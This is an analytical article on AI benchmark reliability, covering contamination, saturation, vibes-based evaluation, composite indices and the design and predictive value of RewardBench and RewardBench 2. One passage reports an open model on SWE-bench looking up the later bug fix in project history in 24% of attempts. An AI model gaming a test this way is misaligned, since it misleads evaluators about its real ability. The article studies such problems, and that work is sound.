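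Lambert also cites a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but Shao and colleagues gave rewards at random, and the benchmark scores of Alibaba's Qwen models still went up. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the ability must have been in the model already. Lambert says that only contamination, where a model has seen the test during training, can explain this. That goes too far, because the random-reward training could have strengthened a useful habit that the model had picked up from legitimate practice on similar problems. Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, says in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* that Qwen models get heavy training on maths and code before post-training begins.

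Models that can use tools may be able to look up the answer instead of remembering it. In SWE-bench, models have to fix real bugs from public software projects, and one open model searched the project's history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts.

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which averages scores from several benchmarks, and 60% of the index now relies on private questions or withheld answers. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, published the next day, Lambert (2026) called this defensible but said he would prefer open tests that many people can check for mistakes. His lecture gives an example of such a mistake from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and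 gives the answer as oganesson. Oganesson is probably a solid and probably isn't noble, and only about five atoms of it have ever existed, all in a laboratory.

### Tests that wear out

Bad answer keys are one reason most benchmarks level off at 90–95%, by Lambert's estimate. Once the leading models score that high, only the hardest and the mislabelled questions remain, and the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the models. Lambert describes a series of periods, each with its own tests: knowledge and style for chatbots, hard maths and code for reasoning models, and now professional work for agents. He says every period so far has ended in saturation.

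Benchmarks now lose their usefulness very quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure that Latent Space also reports and that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score was 0.50% at its release in March, and about half a year later Astra reached 62.7% even with the standard harness.

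The rise in FrontierMath scores from 5% to 97.6% is too large to be noise, so it is strong evidence that models got much better at mathematics. But the scores can't show which of two top-scoring models is better now.

### The "post-benchmark era"

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both aimed at programmers. Lambert barely looked at their benchmark scores. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), he argued that until about 2025 users could feel the difference when a new model scored higher, because companies were still adding basic abilities such as reasoning and tool use. Scores no longer reflected the differences he noticed between models. Codex seemed slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but on mundane tasks, such as tidying up a branch of code and submitting it, it could skip files or put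 things in odd places, while Claude usually did what he wanted. He would recommend Claude to anyone with little software experience.

Lambert uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a warning. It had excellent benchmark scores in November 2025, and commentators announced that Google was back in front. Lambert wrote that two months later Gemini had almost no influence on coding agents, the products he considered most important. He called it a "false king". Claude 4, in May 2025, showed the opposite pattern, with small benchmark gains but a big improvement in use.

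The Gemini case is weaker than Lambert makes it sound. Programmers' lack of interest in Gemini 3 shows that a high average score was a bad guide to which model they would choose. It doesn't show that the scores were misleading, because many of them may have measured skills other than coding, and people also avoid a good model if the coding product around it is poor.

Lambert's remedy is to use the models for real work, regularly and over a long period, and to describe the differences clearly. This is a more disciplined form of vibes-based evaluation, or judging a model by the impression it makes in use. In 2024 he defended vibes-based evaluation as a "sniff test" that even the top laboratories need, as long as people remember their blind spots. Taylor says in the Interconnects interview that he distrusts the headline scores on the first day, pays more attention to the odd tests that people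 invent on the second, and feels real confidence only after a week or two of use.

By that timetable, Lambert's February verdict came too early. He had used the two models evenly for only a few days, after using Claude Code extensively, and he knew which one he was using. He admits that he relied heavily on what other people had written when he judged Codex the better programmer. Friends he trusted praised it highly, but he couldn't reproduce their experience. He was also comparing two products, each with its own harness, and one of his complaints was about a bug in how Claude Code handled the terminal. He may still be right, but another user with other tasks could reach the opposite verdict, and nobody could check which was right. In the same post, he says he misjudged Claude 4 at first.

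Users' impressions can be manipulated too. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026 with very high scores, but users had mixed reactions. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed an allegation that people had been paid to praise the model without disclosing the payment. Lambert said that, as far as he knew, nobody had corroborated it, but he thought many companies paid for praise in this way.

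### One number for open and closed models

People often reduce the gap between open and closed models to a single number, usually from the Artificial Analysis index. Lambert (2026) objected to this in April in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. He argued that the skills that matter change every 12 to 18 months, which changes how well the tests in an index reflect actual use. Developers can also buy or build training tasks that resemble the tests. He thinks leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that.

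Version 5 of the index supported his case six months later. Artificial Analysis reported that the new selection of tests widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open one from 3 points to 12. A point may not mean the same thing on both versions, but people had been quoting the 3-point gap as a fact about the models. Lambert thought the old version had made open models look better than they were, and that the new one might not measure the routine work companies buy them for. He wrote that single indices "should be phased out soon", though he expected this to take a long time.

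Epoch AI's own index has the same weakness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

Lambert still uses indices himself. On his podcast of 2 December 2026, he used one to place Ergo, a new open model from Amazon, six months behind the closed frontier. He took the closed model that Ergo's score had just surpassed, GPT-5.5, and counted the time since its release. This is hard to reconcile with his October post, but understandable, because nobody has a better way to describe the gap in one sentence.

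### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI has tried to measure what Lambert checks by hand. It gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. Test designers prefer easily graded tasks, and they compare models with earlier models more than with people. Developers also sometimes train for the test.

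In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models, including the newer versions of both. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index.

That result supports Lambert's view that a high score is a poor guide to how well a model will do at work. It supports him less on the choice between close rivals, because October's joint leaders were only two points apart on the index, so the index and the work test agreed in that case. It also raises a problem for the idea of a post-benchmark era, because the test Epoch used to find the shortfall is itself a benchmark, though a more expensive and realistic one, with set tasks, written criteria and the same standard for every model.

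The result of such a test also depends on whose work it includes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) tested new models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering, and the paper described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation and GDPx's from industries where its makers expect AI to be most valuable, so neither result may hold for a company that does different work. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own work, which is roughly what Lambert advised in 2023.

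## How is a reward model tested, and does a high score produce a better model?

RLHF trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the assistant also learns the reward model's mistakes. In the March 2024 Interconnects post announcing RewardBench, Lambert called reward models "the fulcrum point of good RLHF" and complained that they were badly documented and that hardly any were openly available.

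Until then, developers mostly tested a reward model by training an assistant with it and judging the assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as expensive and noisy, because the result also depends on many other training choices. Checking whether the reward model matches human choices it wasn't trained on is cheaper, but popular new preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, came without a test set. On the older ones, accuracy couldn't rise much above 60–70% because the people who labelled them disagreed so often.

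### How a reward model learns

The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible on average:

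loss = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. As with Elo scores, only the difference between the two scores matters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the preference pairs directly. The trained assistant can still serve as a reward model, because its probabilities imply a score:

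r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability in the reference model it started from, and β is a constant set during training. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of answer A from −42 to −40 but lowers that of answer B from −34 to −35, A scores 0.2 and B scores −0.1. The trained model is still more likely to write B, but A scores higher because training raised its probability and lowered B's.

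### What RewardBench tests

Each item in RewardBench has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, divide the items into five sections:

| Section | Items | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
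| Chat | 358 | Good answer | Clearly worse answer, often from a weaker model | 1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers the question | Slightly worse, or answers a slightly different question | 1 |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or maths | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution | 1 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Preferred answer in an older dataset | The other answer | ½ |

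Within Reasoning, maths and code count equally, although more than two-thirds of the items are code.

A coding item might ask for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The correct program subtracts one number from the other and ignores any minus sign. The buggy program keeps the sign, so for 1 and 5 it gets −4. That is below any positive threshold, so the program wrongly reports that the numbers are close. If the reward model gives the correct program 1.8 and the buggy one 2.1, it fails the item, and a larger gap, such as 1.8 and 9, would count as the same failure.

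Many of the hardest pairs come from LLMBar, a set designed to fool language models that act as judges. One method is to find or write a similar prompt and use a good answer to it as the rejected answer. That answer is fluent and on nearly the right subject, but it doesn't answer the original question. Lambert and colleagues designed their test set so that chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, because earlier work had found that reward models favour longer answers.

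### What the first results showed

The launch version covered more than 30 reward models, and the June 2024 revision more than 80. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, came first with 89.0%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much more general model used as a judge, scored 88.1%. The best models scored up to 99.4% on Chat, but ArmoRM reached only 76.8% on Chat Hard. Scores on Reasoning ranged from 35% to 97%.

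Even strong reward models made mistakes when the rejected answer was fluent but addressed the wrong question. Starling-RM-34B, fifth among the open models, was right on 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but on only 31.3% of the pairs in which the rejected answer responded to a similar but different prompt, where guessing would have scored about 50%. An assistant trained with it could learn to favour polish over relevance.

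DPO models did worst on the Prior Sets. Those in the top 20 scored between 48% and 56% there, about the same as guessing, while reward models trained as classifiers scored between 71% and 75%. Some of the classifiers had trained on other parts of the datasets used in the Prior Sets, but the Starling models hadn't and still did well. DPO models also need their reference model, and 14 of them lost between 4.5 and 18 points without it.

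Two reward models failed in opposite ways on the Safety section. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher on only 18% of dangerous requests, but it was right on 94.8% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored the refusal higher on 93% of the dangerous requests but was right on only 41.6% of the harmless ones. ArmoRM reached 93% and 87.2%, so a reward model can do well on both. An average over the whole section would partly hide these differences.

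### Contamination and rising scores

ArmoRM averaged 90.8% over the four main sections in June 2024. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a later model from the Chinese company Skywork, reached 93.8%, according to *Think Twice* (2025). It scored only 67.3% on RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers. This suggests its judgements depended partly on style.

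In autumn 2024, Lambert learned that some of the top entries had been trained on a Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs, which included the MagPie prompts that matched prompts in RewardBench. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had written them using MagPie, a method that gives a chatbot an empty conversation template to fill in. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained on some of the test prompts, but said he was far from being able to prove it.

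His technical note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, lists 673 matches, including 233 in maths and 297 in code. The matches cover at most 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 main prompts, since one prompt can count several times. The total also includes Skywork data that didn't come from MagPie. Lambert described matches of up to 13 words in Interconnects, but 13 was the longest run of words his script looked for. One prompt in the Skywork data, for a guessing game about the user's personality, matches a RewardBench prompt for at least 18 words. But the script compared only prompts, so it doesn't show that the reward models were trained on the answers they were later tested on.

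Some of the overlap arose because RewardBench took prompts from other tests, including LLMBar, which had itself taken prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Any dataset derived from Alpaca therefore overlaps a little with RewardBench. Lambert published a cleaned version of the Skywork data and marked the affected models on the leaderboard.

### RewardBench 2

In June 2025 Lambert's team released *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and the team checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used benchmarks. In most sections the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

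One maths item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer says it is acute and scalene. All three rejected answers call it obtuse, and one of them states that 80° is greater than 90°. The reward model has to score the correct answer above all three.

The six sections count equally:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices small factual errors, some of which the team had told a chatbot to insert.
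- Precise instruction following (160) adds a rule that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.
- Math (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety (450) pairs one appropriate response with three that handle a sensitive request badly.
- Focus (495) includes fluent answers to a slightly different question, as in Chat Hard.
- Ties (102) has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should beat every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right answers.

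Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 93.8% to 75.8%, but harder questions don't explain the whole drop, because a model must now beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that beats each wrong answer 93.8% of the time, independently, would beat all three only 82.5% of the time. The best score in the current version of the paper is 84.1%, from a newer Skywork model that scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

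### Choosing answers and training a model

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a good score predicts useful results. They started with best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. An early version of Ai2's Tülu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected one. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

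Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The team used 17 reward models to train the same early Tülu model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The two result columns below show averages over different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
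|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from Tülu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 poor ones built from Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built from Tülu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low score predicted poor training results, but above about 50 the score hardly mattered as long as the reward model came from the same family as the assistant. The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.9, picked the best answers in the best-of-16 test but improved the trained assistant by only 0.4 points. The correlation between score and training result is about −0.72 across the 14 models that remain when the three poor ones are excluded.

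Malik and colleagues don't fully explain the family effect they identified, but they found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on. Reinforcement learning is probably also less predictable than best-of-N, where the reward model can only choose among 16 ordinary answers. During reinforcement learning, the assistant changes over thousands of steps and may drift towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates.

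The paper recommends that developers copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own assistant, instead of downloading the top-scoring one. That is sensible, but it means the leaderboard ranking is little help in choosing a finished reward model for RLHF.

### Independent evidence

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found a worse problem with the original RewardBench. They used nine highly ranked reward models to label training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a separate copy with DPO on each set of labels, and put the results on Chatbot Arena. After 12,190 votes, higher RewardBench scores went with worse assistants. The table shows the five reward models whose RewardBench scores *Think Twice* also lists:

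| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | – | 1178 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0% | 1172 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 1173 |

The margins of error are about 10 points, so the last four assistants can't be distinguished from the untrained model. The experiment measured what Arena voters like, while RewardBench mostly tests whether an answer is correct or safe. A reward model could judge correctness and safety well and still produce an assistant that voters find dull.

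Frick and colleagues propose a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which uses human votes from the Arena and answers that a program can check. They report a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. But with only nine assistants, the 95% range is roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared many measures before finding the best ones. Frick also helped build Athene, the reward model family that came first and second in the experiment. They also found that a reward model's weakest category predicts more than its average. This is plausible, because training can exploit any weakness, but it rests on the same nine assistants.

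In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels deliberately reversed. To avoid collecting human votes, they treated each model in turn as the true human preference. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with results at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Testing more answers per prompt improved the prediction, which supports the four-answer format of RewardBench 2. However, the experiment used no actual human preferences, and all ten reward models came from the same Llama model, so it couldn't detect the family effect.

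*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why accuracy isn't enough. It proves that an assistant learns slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the assistant tends to write. A reward model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order, is perfectly accurate on them, but the assistant will learn slowly because the scores are so close. A reward model that makes an occasional mistake but separates good answers from bad ones more widely can train the assistant faster. The spread also depends on which answers the assistant writes, so the best reward model for one assistant may be a poor choice for another. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues, though they didn't test whether it caused them.

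The problem remained in 2026. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that act as reward models and have similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve the accuracy metric by weighting each mistake by how much harm it does in training. This usually predicted results better across three model families, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track both best-of-N and PPO results much more closely than those of other benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it applies to a narrower task.

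### Does RewardBench avoid the faults of other leaderboards?

RewardBench largely avoids the faults that Lambert criticised first. Its code, prompts and answers are public, so anyone can rerun a score. The 2024 paper left out private companies' reward models because outsiders couldn't reproduce their results. Ai2 has an interest in the ranking because it also trains reward models, but its best entry ranks only eleventh in the RewardBench 2 table. Lambert's team also published evidence that their own benchmark is a poor guide to how reward models perform in reinforcement learning.

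RewardBench does worse on contamination and saturation. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) reports that a new Skywork model raised the record on the original RewardBench from 95.1% to 97.8%. Wang, who also works on reward models, suspected that the model had learned the tests. On JudgeBench, another public benchmark, Wang removed an irrelevant instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. The new model's score fell by 13.6 points, while those of four other Skywork models fell by about 5. This is good evidence that the new model overfit to one part of JudgeBench, but not of cheating or of contamination in RewardBench. Wang also noted that Lambert's contamination flag could encourage developers to hide their training data, and proposed keeping some test data secret. Lambert generally prefers open tests, but here openness made the overlap easier to both find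 and exploit.

RewardBench also combines different skills into one average, which Lambert dislikes in general AI indices. The averages hide the opposite safety failures of UltraRM and Qwen, and give Ties the same weight as Safety. The section scores are public, so a careful developer can ignore the average, but a ranked list encourages people to pick the top entry.

Reward models have become less necessary for some kinds of training. If a maths problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests, a script can check the assistant's response and set the reward. Ai2 used such rewards to train Tülu 3 in 2024. Nearly half of the main items in the original RewardBench are maths or code, which a script can now often check. In RewardBench 2, maths and precise instructions make up only 18% of the prompts.

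No simple script can decide whether an essay answers the question or whether a refusal is reasonable. Maths can also be hard to check automatically. Malik and colleagues found that rounding, units and long answers caused errors in automatic grading, so they checked every maths item by hand. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and choose among finished answers.
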